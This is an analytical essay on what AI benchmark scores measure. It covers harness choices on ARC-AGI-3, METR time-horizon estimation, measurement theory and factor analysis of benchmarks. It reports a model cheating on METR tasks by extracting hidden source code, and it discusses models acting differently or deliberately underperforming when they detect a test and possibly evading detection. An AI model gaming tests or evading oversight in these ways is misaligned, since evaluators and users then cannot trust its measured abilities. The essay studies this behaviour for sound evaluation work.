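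Both harnesses are defensible. ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and thinks that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues for the other harness. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and condensed histories, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its argument is sound for anyone who wants to know how the model performs in ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, because both use those settings.

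Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. Of the 92 points between those scores, 37 are the difference between Astra's best results in the two harnesses.

### Which answers count?

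A scoring rule can also leave a measurand loosely defined, as with METR's time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A four-hour horizon therefore measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do.

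To estimate a horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on each task several times and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people a time t, the curve is:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and a β of 1, the chance of success is 80% on a one-hour task (odds of 4 to 1) and 20% on a 16-hour task (odds of 1 to 4).

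GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in its usual harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task disallows. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR estimated the horizon under three rules for such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
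|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. The upper end of the interval under the usual rule is eight times its lower end, but the interval still contains neither of the other estimates. METR computes its intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the model's attempts, which shows how much the estimate might change with other tasks of the same kind. The scoring rule is the same in every resample, so the interval doesn't account for uncertainty about the rule.

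The rules suit different purposes. Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model completes tasks by permitted means. It may understate what the model could do, since a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task properly without one. Counting cheating as success measures whether the model can pass by any means, which someone worried about AI agents evading restrictions might want to know. Discarding the runs is less neutral than it seems, because it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. This also increased the sampling uncertainty, which more long tasks on which the model didn't cheat would have reduced.

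METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It also thinks that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a definition that settled how to count cheating would still leave uncertainty about those effects.

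### Whose hours, and which tasks?

Some analysis choices matter less than the treatment of cheating. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) compares many defensible ways of analysing the same results, focusing on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Trying different curves changed that estimate by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

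In one check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change made the model's results better than they really were. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve decline slowly, so it reaches a 50% success rate later. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours that could have corrected the curve.

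Most of the alternatives gave results inside the reported intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. Sampling therefore added more uncertainty than these choices did. METR considers task selection the most important source of uncertainty.

Some of the disagreement between methods is about estimation rather than definition. If the measurand is the task length at which the model's true success rate is 50%, one curve may describe the results better than another, and more tasks would help show which. When METR tested how well the curves predicted results on held-out groups of tasks, a version with the same β for every model did best.

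However, more tasks would not settle whose completion times should count. In a January note on the limits of time horizons (METR, 2026), one of the original paper's main authors points out that top engineers would be faster than the professionals METR hired. When several people completed the same task, METR used the geometric mean of their times, and the ordinary mean would have been about 25% higher. If using the ordinary mean raised every task's estimated length by 25%, a 12-hour horizon would become 15 hours with no change in the model.

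The choice of mean makes a difference of 25%, which is small compared with the current sampling uncertainty of a factor of 2 in each direction. If METR had 16 times as many tasks as the roughly 230 it used, all independent and of the same kinds, the interval would shrink to a factor of about 1.19, and the choice of mean would matter more than the sampling. Similarly, better instruments made it necessary to specify the temperature of the steel bar.

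The type of task matters far more than the type of mean. According to the January note, METR found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer through its visual display were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of 3 to 7.5 minutes on visual computer tasks. Resampling the software tasks can't detect this difference, so the interval around "the model's time horizon" is too narrow unless readers know that the phrase means software and research tasks.

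Even when the type of task is fixed, what is measured can change while its name stays the same. In January 2026, METR (2026) announced a new version, *Time Horizon 1.1*, and reported that it had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, bringing the total to 228. METR numbers the versions, so readers can at least see that figures from different versions are not strictly comparable.

The phrase "50% success" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that a model always succeeds on half the tasks or that it succeeds half the time on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the truth is in between. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 fails a task of that length,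 trying again may or may not help.

### A test or a real task

Some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. A definition that doesn't cover this leaves open whether the score describes the model's behaviour when it detects a test or when it treats the task as real.

Suppose a model recognises 40% of a benchmark's items as test items. It solves 90% of those, perhaps because it puts more effort into them, and 70% of the others. Its score is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 70% = 78%, but it would solve only 70% of requests from users whose requests never look like a test. The score could also be too low, if the model deliberately did worse on items it recognised as test items.

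METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment". Its summary doesn't include how often this happened or how much it changed the results, so readers can't use it to correct the time horizon. METR was more worried about how such awareness would affect tests of a model's intentions. If a later model misbehaved much less, that might be because it had learned to evade detection, and METR thinks an ordinary pre-release evaluation could not rule this out.

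An evaluator could tighten the definition by specifying performance on tasks that the model takes to be real. That may not be enough, as Bokulich and Parker's discussion of the metal bar suggests. Even if the definition specifies a temperature of 20.0 degrees, it may be impossible to keep the whole bar at exactly that temperature. Metrologists treat this imperfect realisation of a definition as a separate source of uncertainty. A thermometer at least shows how far the bar is from 20 degrees, but an evaluator has no equally direct way to check whether a model takes a task to be real.

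### Writing the concept down first

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to deal with loose definitions before testing begins. It adapts a framework from political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, who distinguished four levels of measurement. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term. The systematized concept is one explicit formulation of it. The measurement instrument is the procedure that produces results, and the measurements are the results themselves. Wallach and colleagues think machine-learning researchers usually jump from the background concept straight to the instrument.

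Their main example is demeaning text written by an AI system. The background concept includes every possible definition of "demeaning". A researcher might choose one that refers to dehumanizing or offensive associations, but that is still too broad, so the researcher breaks it down into patterns of language, such as equating a social group with an animal, an object or a disease. The researcher then trains a program to recognise those patterns and runs it on the system's output. In contrast, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, relied on online workers who were given only a broad definition. The workers had to use their own ideas of a stereotype, which may have contradicted one another.

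The second level separates disputes about whether the written concept captures what people care about from disputes about whether the instrument measures that concept. People who know nothing about machine learning can take part in the first kind. The second kind is hard to judge if nobody has written the concept down.

METR's evaluation of Sol leaves room for dispute about both the concept and the instrument. METR had already defined cheating in writing and had a usual rule for handling it, so it could report 11.3 hours as the answer to a fairly specific question. People can still disagree about the concept, because they may not agree that cheating should count as failure. They can also question the instrument, since METR's reviewers may not have found all the cheating. If they missed some, 11.3 hours is probably too high even under METR's own rule.

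Wallach and colleagues see the value of their approach in stating precisely what an instrument measures. They expect it to expose the ways evaluations fall short of what their designers wanted, but they warn that it won't fix every problem with evaluations. It also doesn't tell an evaluator which of several reasonable formulations to choose.

### Several definitions side by side

When several definitions are defensible, evaluators can report a result for each. METR did this with its three rules for cheating, and ARC Prize now plans to list results from both harnesses on its leaderboard. Evaluators can also list the reasonable options for each choice and calculate the result for every combination. Two harnesses, three rules for cheating and two sets of tasks would give 12 results.

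Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, discuss a similar abundance in economics, where researchers use language models to turn newspaper articles and other documents into data. A researcher can ask a model to draft many scoring guides for a concept such as uncertainty about economic policy. Each guide may be plausible but draw the concept's boundary in a slightly different place, so picking one means choosing between constructs. Dell and Rambachan compare this to the 1990s, when cheap computing let economists run thousands of versions of a statistical analysis and the field had to work out how to constrain the choice among them. A researcher can easily pick the measure that gives the result they want. Publishing all the results makes that harder, but Dell and Rambachan also want researchers to check their measures against explicit criteria, because having many measures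 doesn't help if they are all poor.

The ends of a range of results across definitions depend on which definitions someone thought to include, and the calculation doesn't make any result more probable than another, so the range is not a confidence interval. Averaging the results doesn't help either, since the average of Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% is 81.3%, a score it did not get in any harness.

The range is most useful for checking a particular conclusion. Astra seems much better than Sol at these games in both kinds of harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. With retained reasoning and condensed histories, Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort and Sol scored 38.3%, though this comparison is rough because Sol's score comes from the public games and Astra's comes from a different set. The conclusion that Astra has almost nothing left to gain on ARC-AGI-3 holds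 in only one of the two harnesses. Similarly, Sol's estimated horizon is above 10 hours under all three rules for scoring cheating, but above 100 hours only if cheating counts as success.

### What a narrower definition costs

The engineer could measure the flattened ball's average diameter very precisely, but if the ball has to pass through a ring 20.01 mm wide, the average is the wrong quantity to measure. The ball could average less than 20.01 mm and still get stuck at its equator. The original question, "What is its diameter?", was vague, but it could still refer to the diameter at the equator.

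Narrowing the definition of what an evaluation measures moves uncertainty out of the score and into the inference from the score. "The share of ARC-AGI-3 games that Astra solves efficiently in the Standard harness at maximum effort" has much less definitional uncertainty than "how good Astra is at learning new games". But someone who wants to know the second has to infer it from the first, and doubt about the harness then becomes doubt about that inference, which the score's error bars don't include.

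METR designed its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. Such tasks are fair to people and models, and different evaluators should agree on the scores. METR acknowledges that they are much "cleaner" than most paid work, which depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with a project and working with other people. In METR's original study, models did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the results as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

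Mari and colleagues argue that redefining everyday quantities until they have a single value is usually inappropriate, and that metrologists should have mathematical tools for loosely defined ones. This seems right for AI evaluations when people need to answer the looser question. A company deciding whether to let a model manage a software project learns more from a rough idea of how well the model handles unclear instructions than from an exact success rate on tasks with clear instructions.

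METR has since broadened what it measures. In November 2026 it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Usefulness is closer to what people want to know about automated research than passing a set of automatic checks is, but it is a looser criterion, and two competent researchers could disagree about the same design.

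## When can greater precision show what is being measured?

In most of the examples so far, a more precise score did little to clarify what the score meant. In physics, greater precision has often clarified more about what was being measured, and has even shown that a familiar substance was not what people thought. Much of this difference comes from what each field's theories predict.

### Predicting a number or a direction

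Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the network account of constructs in 1955. In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), Meehl argued that better experiments make it harder for a theory to pass a test in physics, but easier in much of psychology.

A theory in physics usually predicts a number, or at least the shape of a curve. Physicists measure the quantity and check whether the result is within measurement error of the prediction. A more precise instrument has a smaller error, so fewer results count as agreement and a false theory is less likely to pass the test.

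A theory in psychology usually predicts only that one group will score higher than another. Researchers test the null hypothesis that there is no difference or a difference in the opposite direction. If the data would be very improbable under the null hypothesis, they reject it and count the result as support for their theory.

Meehl argued that two groups are almost never exactly equal on anything. He and David Lykken analysed data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors, covering 45 miscellaneous variables such as birth order, club membership and interest in woodworking. They found a statistically significant relationship in 91% of the pairs of variables. A sufficiently precise experiment will therefore find a difference in one direction or the other. Meehl imagined pairing theories with experiments at random. The theories would have nothing to do with the experiments, but they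 would still predict the right direction half the time. So as precision improves, a worthless theory's chance of passing the test approaches ½.

Suppose some theories about training methods are worthless, in that their predictions are unrelated to the methods' true effects on a benchmark score. Those effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. An evaluator tests each theory by comparing a model trained with the method to one trained without it, both scoring around 80%. One theory predicts that the method raises the score, and passes if the gain is statistically significant at the 5% level. Another predicts a gain of 3 points, and passes if the observed gain is within 1.96 standard errors of 3.

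| Items given to each model | Chance that "raises the score" passes | Chance that "raises it by 3 points" passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 33% | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 48% | 1% |

With 100 items, almost any result is compatible with a gain of 3 points, so a pass is very weak evidence for the theory. With a million items, a true theory would still pass 95% of the time, so a pass favours it over a worthless one by about 66 to 1. In a precise experiment, a pass can never favour the theory that predicts only a direction by much more than 2 to 1.

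Meehl's argument also applies to the networks he had helped to introduce. Freiesleben's network for reasoning predicts that models that reason well should also have good working memory, but it predicts only the direction of this correlation. The more models researchers test, the more easily this law could pass even if it were worthless. If the network predicted a correlation of 0.60, testing more models would make the law harder to satisfy. The network also predicts that emotional intelligence is unrelated to reasoning. If hardly any two variables are completely unrelated, researchers who test enough models will reject this second law even if the network is nearly right.

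### How close is close enough?

Serlin and Lapsley (1985), in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, propose that researchers specify in advance how close a result has to be to the prediction. Researchers would set a margin around zero for a law that predicts no relation, and a minimum effect size for a law that predicts a direction. A tiny difference in the right direction would then not count as support, even in a perfectly precise experiment.

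Suppose a worthless theory in the training example has to predict a gain of at least 2 points. It passes 3% of the time with 100 items and 15% of the time with a million. Greater precision still makes the test easier to pass, but the limit on the theory's pass rate is now 16% instead of 50%.

Serlin and Lapsley think physicists need a margin too. They assume that no theory is exactly true, so without a margin a perfectly precise experiment would refute every theory in physics. They also object that Meehl's urns are imaginary, since psychologists derive predictions from theories rather than drawing them at random. This objection seems to miss the purpose of the urns. Meehl used them to work out how often a theory with no merit would pass, which researchers need to know before they treat a pass as evidence of merit.

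How the margin was chosen affects what a pass shows. If an evaluator requires a gain of 2 points because a smaller gain would not be worth the cost of training, a pass shows that the method is useful. The pass is much weaker evidence for the theory of why the method works, because the theory did not predict the 2 points.

Andrew Gelman's 2026 blog post, *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and . . .*, explains the main point of Meehl's article. In his account, physicists test the model they are interested in, so they learn something when the data finally refute it. For example, astronomers replaced circular orbits with ellipses, and eventually adopted general relativity. Psychologists, by contrast, usually test a hypothesis of no effect that nobody believed in the first place.

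Gelman thinks that strong mathematical models of human behaviour are gross oversimplifications, including prospect theory, which describes how people choose between risks. He therefore doesn't conclude that psychologists should imitate physicists. He would rather have researchers build the best model they can, use it while it works, and improve it when the data show where it fails.

One reader commented on the post that predictions in physics are ranges too, since they depend on estimated constants. In this reader's view, a prediction is a good test if it rules out results that people would otherwise have expected. Predicting only the direction of a change can sometimes do this, for example when some evaluators think that more time to work on a problem will help a model and others think that it will lead the model to abandon correct answers.

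### When explanations predict different scores

Precision can also help an evaluator choose between explanations of a benchmark score when they predict different scores. In the earlier Bayesian example, reasoning and recall both predicted that the model would solve 80% of the word problems, so the scores could not distinguish them. Suppose instead that one evaluator has studied the model's arithmetic mistakes and calculates that it would solve 80% of the problems by working them out. Another has found three quarters of the problems in the model's training data and calculates that it would solve 75% if it could only recall answers.

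If the model solves 80 out of 100 problems, the likelihood ratio is (0.80/0.75)^80 × (0.20/0.25)^20, or about 2 to 1 in favour of reasoning. If it solves 800 out of 1,000, the ratio is about 1,100 to 1. The additional 900 problems are of the same kind as the first 100, so they add only precision, which is what the evaluators need in this case.

The number of problems the evaluators need depends on the gap between the two explanations' predictions. If the gap were half as wide, they would need roughly four times as many problems to reach the same odds. If there were no gap, more problems would not help, and they would need a different test on which the explanations predict different results. They could alter 50 of the problems, for example by changing the numbers. The model should do almost as well as before, say 78%, if it works the problems out, but much worse, say 50%, if it recalls answers,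 because many of the remembered answers will now be wrong.

| Test | Prediction if it reasons | Prediction if it recalls | Observed | Odds in favour of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 original problems | 80% | 75% | 80% | 2 to 1 |
| 1,000 original problems | 80% | 75% | 80% | 1,100 to 1 |
| Any number of original problems | 80% | 80% | 80% | 1 to 1 |
| 50 altered problems | 78% | 50% | 78% | 4,000 to 1 |

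Even when the two explanations differ by 5 points on the original problems, it would take about 1,200 of those to provide as much evidence as the 50 altered ones. (Researchers have run many experiments with altered benchmark items, and the results are less tidy than this.)

Vague predictions weaken the evidence. Suppose the first evaluator could predict only that a model that reasons would solve between 70% and 90% of the problems, with every value in that range equally likely. Then 80 correct answers out of 100 would favour neither explanation, and 800 out of 1,000 would favour reasoning by about 170 to 1 instead of 1,100 to 1.

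More precision could also show that both explanations are wrong. If the model solved 32 of the 50 altered problems, or 64%, the result would be roughly two standard errors from each prediction, and the evaluators could reasonably suspect that the gap was due to chance. If it solved 320 of 500, also 64%, the result would be more than six standard errors from both. They would then have to consider a third explanation, perhaps that the model works out some problems and recalls others.

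### The weight of nitrogen

The English physicist Lord Rayleigh discovered a new gas because two measurements that should have agreed did not. Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms* reprints and annotates his 1895 lecture on the discovery. He had been measuring the densities of gases as accurately as he could to test a hypothesis that the atomic weights of the elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's.

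To get nitrogen, Rayleigh removed the oxygen from air by mixing the air with ammonia and passing the mixture through a red-hot tube. After a few measurements agreed, he thought the work was finished. But he then tried a second method, removing the oxygen with red-hot copper instead. This nitrogen was heavier by one part in a thousand, and the difference became clearer when he repeated the measurements.

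About a seventh of the nitrogen from the first method came from the ammonia and not from the air. Rayleigh thought it a mistake to try to get rid of a discrepancy, and tried to make this one larger. He replaced the air with pure oxygen, so that all the nitrogen came from ammonia. The difference grew about fivefold, to half a percent. He then prepared nitrogen in several other ways and weighed the amount that filled the same glass globe under standard conditions:

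| Source of the nitrogen | Weights in grams | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Air (three methods) | 2.3103, 2.3100, 2.3102 | 2.3102 |
| Chemical compounds (five methods) | 2.3001, 2.2990, 2.2987, 2.2985, 2.2987 | 2.2990 |

The averages differ by about 11 milligrams, while the weights within each group differ by less than 2. Rayleigh first suspected that the lighter gas contained nitrogen molecules that had split into single atoms. Such atoms should recombine over time, which would make the gas denser, but its density did not change in eight months. That left the possibility that nitrogen from air contained something heavier.

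Rayleigh and the chemist William Ramsay each removed the nitrogen from this gas. Rayleigh used electric sparks to combine the nitrogen with oxygen, and Ramsay passed the gas over hot magnesium. About 1% of the gas remained, and it would not react with anything they tried. They called it argon. When they treated nitrogen from chemical compounds in the same way, hardly anything was left.

Some people thought argon might be a form of nitrogen with three atoms per molecule. Such a gas would be 21 times as dense as hydrogen, but Ramsay measured about 19.9. For the true density to be 21, about 14% of his sample would have had to be ordinary nitrogen, and he could easily have detected 2% from the light the gas gave off. A less precise measurement would not have ruled out the three-atom form of nitrogen.

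Rayleigh won the 1904 Nobel Prize in physics and Ramsay won that year's prize in chemistry, according to the American Physical Society's *Lord Rayleigh and the Discovery of Argon*.

Rayleigh needed precision to see the discrepancy. According to the notes to the lecture, a difference of 0.1% is worth pursuing only if each method gives results that agree more closely than that. But if he had used only one method, he could have weighed the gas a thousand times and obtained a very exact density for a mixture he called nitrogen. He learned what he was weighing because chemists expected pure nitrogen to weigh the same whatever it was made from. In Meehl's terms, the theory predicted a difference of exactly zero.

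An evaluator could do something similar. Suppose a model scores 2 points lower on a version of a benchmark in which one problem in seven is newly written. With 100 problems in each version, the drop would look like chance, but with 10,000 it would be more than three standard errors. The evaluator could then write a version with only new problems. If the new problems are responsible for the drop, it should grow to about 14 points on that version. The evaluator could then test whether the new problems are unfamiliar to the model or simply harder.

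### Thermometers and temperature

Rayleigh had balances that everybody trusted and a clear idea of what weight was, whereas the first people to build thermometers had no trusted instrument and no clear idea of what temperature was.

Suppose two thermometers contain different liquids. Both read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, but in the same warm bath one reads 50 and the other 44. At least one of the liquids must expand unevenly as it warms. To find out which, someone would have to measure the bath with a thermometer they already knew to be accurate. Finer markings would not help, because the readings might then be 50.00 and 44.00.

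To test a theory about a quantity, scientists need a reliable way to measure it, but to check that a method is reliable, they need a theory of the quantity. Philosophers call this the problem of coordination. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) describes some early responses. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed defining a quantity by the operation that measures it, so that rulers and timed light pulses would, strictly speaking, measure two different kinds of length. Evaluators who treat the average score on a benchmark as the capability itself take a similar position. Ernst Mach thought that scientists choose a standard thermometer fluid by convention, and that there is no fact about which fluid expands evenly until they have chosen one.

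Hasok Chang, whose historical work Tal summarises, argues that the circle is harmless because scientists improve something each time they go round it. People first ordered objects roughly by how hot or cold they felt. They then built thermoscopes, which respond to heat but have no numbered scale, and later thermometers. Each instrument had to largely agree with earlier ways of judging temperature, but it could also correct them. More stable instruments allowed scientists to test theories more precisely, and better theories helped them build more stable instruments. This process, which Chang calls epistemic iteration, improved the concept of temperature as well as the thermometers.

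In the mid-nineteenth century, scientists chose the expansion of air as their standard for measuring temperature, partly on the evidence of detailed experiments on how reproducible the readings were with different fluids. If two thermometers of the same type give different readings in the same bath, at least one of them is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the true temperature. Poor agreement is therefore a good reason to reject a type of thermometer, but good agreement is weaker evidence for accepting one, because all thermometers of that type could share an error.

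Thomas Kuhn was more cautious about what precise measurements can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains his argument that scientists usually accept a theory long before they can test it with precise measurements, and then use the theory to judge the measurements. John Dalton's law that elements combine in whole-number proportions initially conflicted with some of the best data, and chemists improved their techniques by assuming that the law was right. In Kuhn's view, precise measurements eventually reveal anomalies, but they test a theory only against a rival that tries to explain those anomalies. The two explanations of the 80% score fit this view, because the evidence came from comparing their predictions.

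### From a reading to a result

Tal distinguishes an instrument's indication from the outcome of a measurement. An indication is the final state of the instrument, such as the height of a column of mercury or the marks on a questionnaire. An outcome is a claim about the object, such as that its temperature is 20 degrees, give or take half a degree. To infer an outcome from an indication, scientists need a model of how the object, the instrument and the surroundings affect each other. For example, someone measuring a length with a metal rod must correct for the rod's expansion in warm weather. With a different model, the same indication can lead to a different outcome, as when evaluators with different assumptions about familiarity inferred different capabilities from one benchmark score.

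On this model-based view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists can check whether they are measuring the right thing by testing whether their results fit background theory and whether results from different instruments, environments and models agree. Rayleigh's measurements of nitrogen from two sources failed the second check, and resolving the disagreement led to the discovery of argon in the air.

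Tal doubts that repeated refinement will work as well for psychological questionnaires. Whether a questionnaire measures well-being depends partly on ethical judgements about what makes a life go well, and these judgements may differ between contexts. Asking everyone the same questions can also be a poor way to learn what people think about their lives.

AI evaluators have a further difficulty because a new benchmark often changes what developers train their models to do, whereas a better thermometer doesn't change the temperature at which water boils. The relation between the score and the capability may then change before anyone has finished improving the test. But evaluators can rerun an old model under new conditions as often as they like, as long as it is still available.

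### Do theories of AI capability predict numbers?

Many claims about AI capabilities are directional. The claim that a new model reasons better than the last one implies only that it should score higher on a reasoning test. A precise comparison will nearly always find some difference, and developers have many ways to raise a score without improving reasoning.

Some formulas also make numerical predictions, which precise data can refute. Scaling laws predict how much a language model's errors in predicting text will fall as developers increase its size and training data. The structured capabilities model, a recent statistical model, uses a language model's size to help estimate the capabilities behind its benchmark scores. METR's curve predicts how often a model will complete tasks of a given length. But researchers fit these formulas to earlier results without first explaining how a model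 solves a problem, so a good fit is compatible with many explanations.

A theory of how a model solves problems could be tested more severely. Suppose a model works through word problems one step at a time, is equally likely to make a mistake at every step, and never recovers from one. If it solves 96% of two-step problems, it should solve 0.96^5, or about 82%, of ten-step problems, which have five times as many steps. If it recalls answers instead, its success rate should depend on which problems it saw in training, with no particular reason to be 82%.

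Suppose that the model solves 75% of the ten-step problems. If the evaluator used 100 problems of each length, the 96% is uncertain by about 2 points, which makes the prediction uncertain by about 8. Including the sampling error in the 75%, the standard error of the comparison is about 9 points, so a gap of 6.5 points is consistent with the theory. With 10,000 problems of each length, the standard error is about 0.9 points. The gap would then be about seven standard errors, and the theory would have to be rejected in its present form. The extra precision works here as Meehl described for physics, and it reduces the uncertainty in the prediction as well as in the observation.

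The evaluator would still have to find out which part of the theory was false. Perhaps later steps are harder, or the model loses track of long texts. Meehl complained that psychologists often saved their theories by blaming an extra assumption of this kind. Serlin and Lapsley, following the philosopher Imre Lakatos, consider it reasonable to protect a theory as long as the changes lead to new predictions and some of these turn out to be right. For example, the evaluator could test the long-text explanation by padding the two-step problems, as suggested earlier for Model A. An evaluator who blamed long texts without testing this would have learned very little from the 20,000 problems.

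If the model instead solved 82% of the ten-step problems, with an error of less than a percentage point, the evaluator would have fairly strong evidence that the score reflects a rate of mistakes per step. This would considerably reduce the doubt about what the test measures, because a competing explanation would have to predict the same score, and preferably the scores for problems of other lengths too. People could still disagree about whether making few mistakes per step is what they mean by mathematical reasoning, and giving the model more problems would not settle that.

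## Can many benchmarks together identify a capability?

Evaluators seldom have a theory that predicts an exact score, but they have plenty of data, since leaderboards record how thousands of language models scored on the same sets of tasks. If the models that do well on word problems also do well on proofs, but not especially well on history questions, the two mathematics benchmarks may reflect a single mathematical capability. A faulty answer key or awkward answer format in one benchmark also matters less if the other benchmarks don't share it.

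### Summarising scores with factors

Factor analysis is the standard way to look for such patterns. It accounts for the correlations between test scores with a few latent variables, called factors. With one factor, and with everything scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a model's score on a benchmark is:

score = loading × factor + error

A benchmark's loading is its correlation with the factor. The error includes chance and anything specific to that benchmark, such as its answer format. If the errors are independent, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Suppose four benchmarks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The first two correlate at 0.72, the last two at 0.42, and the other four pairs between 0.48 and 0.63. If the observed correlations were very different from these products, the analyst would reject the single factor and try two.

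So the correlations can show that one factor is not enough. They say much less about what the factors are. Suppose that word problems and proofs correlate at 0.68 across models, that history and geography questions also correlate at 0.68, and that each mathematics benchmark correlates at 0.32 with each factual one. Two factors fit these correlations exactly, but they can do so in different ways:

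| Benchmark | Solution A: general factor | Solution A: maths versus facts | Solution B: maths factor | Solution B: facts factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 0.707 | 0.424 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Proofs | 0.707 | 0.424 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| History | 0.707 | −0.424 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Geography | 0.707 | −0.424 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings on each factor, summed across the factors. For word problems and history, solution A gives 0.707 × 0.707 − 0.424 × 0.424 = 0.32, and solution B gives 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.32. Yet in solution A a general factor accounts for 74% of the variation that the factors explain, while in solution B the two factors account for half each.

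Statisticians call the step from one solution to the other a rotation. Because both solutions imply the same correlations, adding items or models could not help analysts choose between them. Analysts usually choose a rotation that makes most loadings either large or close to zero, because such factors are easier to name. They can also do a confirmatory analysis, in which they decide beforehand which loadings are zero. They can then test that choice against the scores, but they need a theory to choose the zeros.

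Even a single factor that fits well can have several meanings. Suppose four skills are unrelated inside the models, but developers who put more effort into training improve all four. Each score is 0.8 × training effort + 0.6 × the separate skill. Every pair of benchmarks then correlates at 0.8², or 0.64, and factor analysis finds one general factor with a loading of 0.8 on every benchmark. Here the factor is training effort, but model size or shared training data could produce the same pattern. An evaluator could test the training-effort explanation by comparing only models with the same training effort. If the explanation is right, the correlations should vanish among those models.

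The correlations between items may not even have a common cause. Truong and Koyejo also describe network models, which treat these correlations as direct associations between items instead of signs of a shared ability. They point out that network models and common-cause models can be hard to distinguish using data.

### The general factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for such a factor among models on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of openly available models. Removing redundant models reduced their sample from 3,862 to 591. They expected the tasks to divide into separate factors, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, in line with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which Freiesleben also borrows.

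No such division fitted the data acceptably. A simpler statistical model did, with a general factor that had high loadings on every test and a second factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. The size of the AI models explained about a quarter of the variation in this factor. Ilić and Gignac called it artificial general ability, but their title leaves open whether it indicates general intelligence or achievement.

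Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that capabilities comprise three factors rather than one. They named these comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The comprehension factor correlated at 0.43 with language modelling, 0.51 with reasoning, and 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Factors this closely related can share a general factor, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to. The sample of models was also small, and the fit was well below what psychologists usually accept.

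*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner et al., 2025) warns against using such correlations to validate new benchmarks. Its hypothetical example is IntelliBench, whose designers say it measures general intelligence because its scores correlate with those on older "intelligence" benchmarks. If the older benchmarks actually measure how much computing power developers used for training, the correlation is evidence that IntelliBench measures that too.

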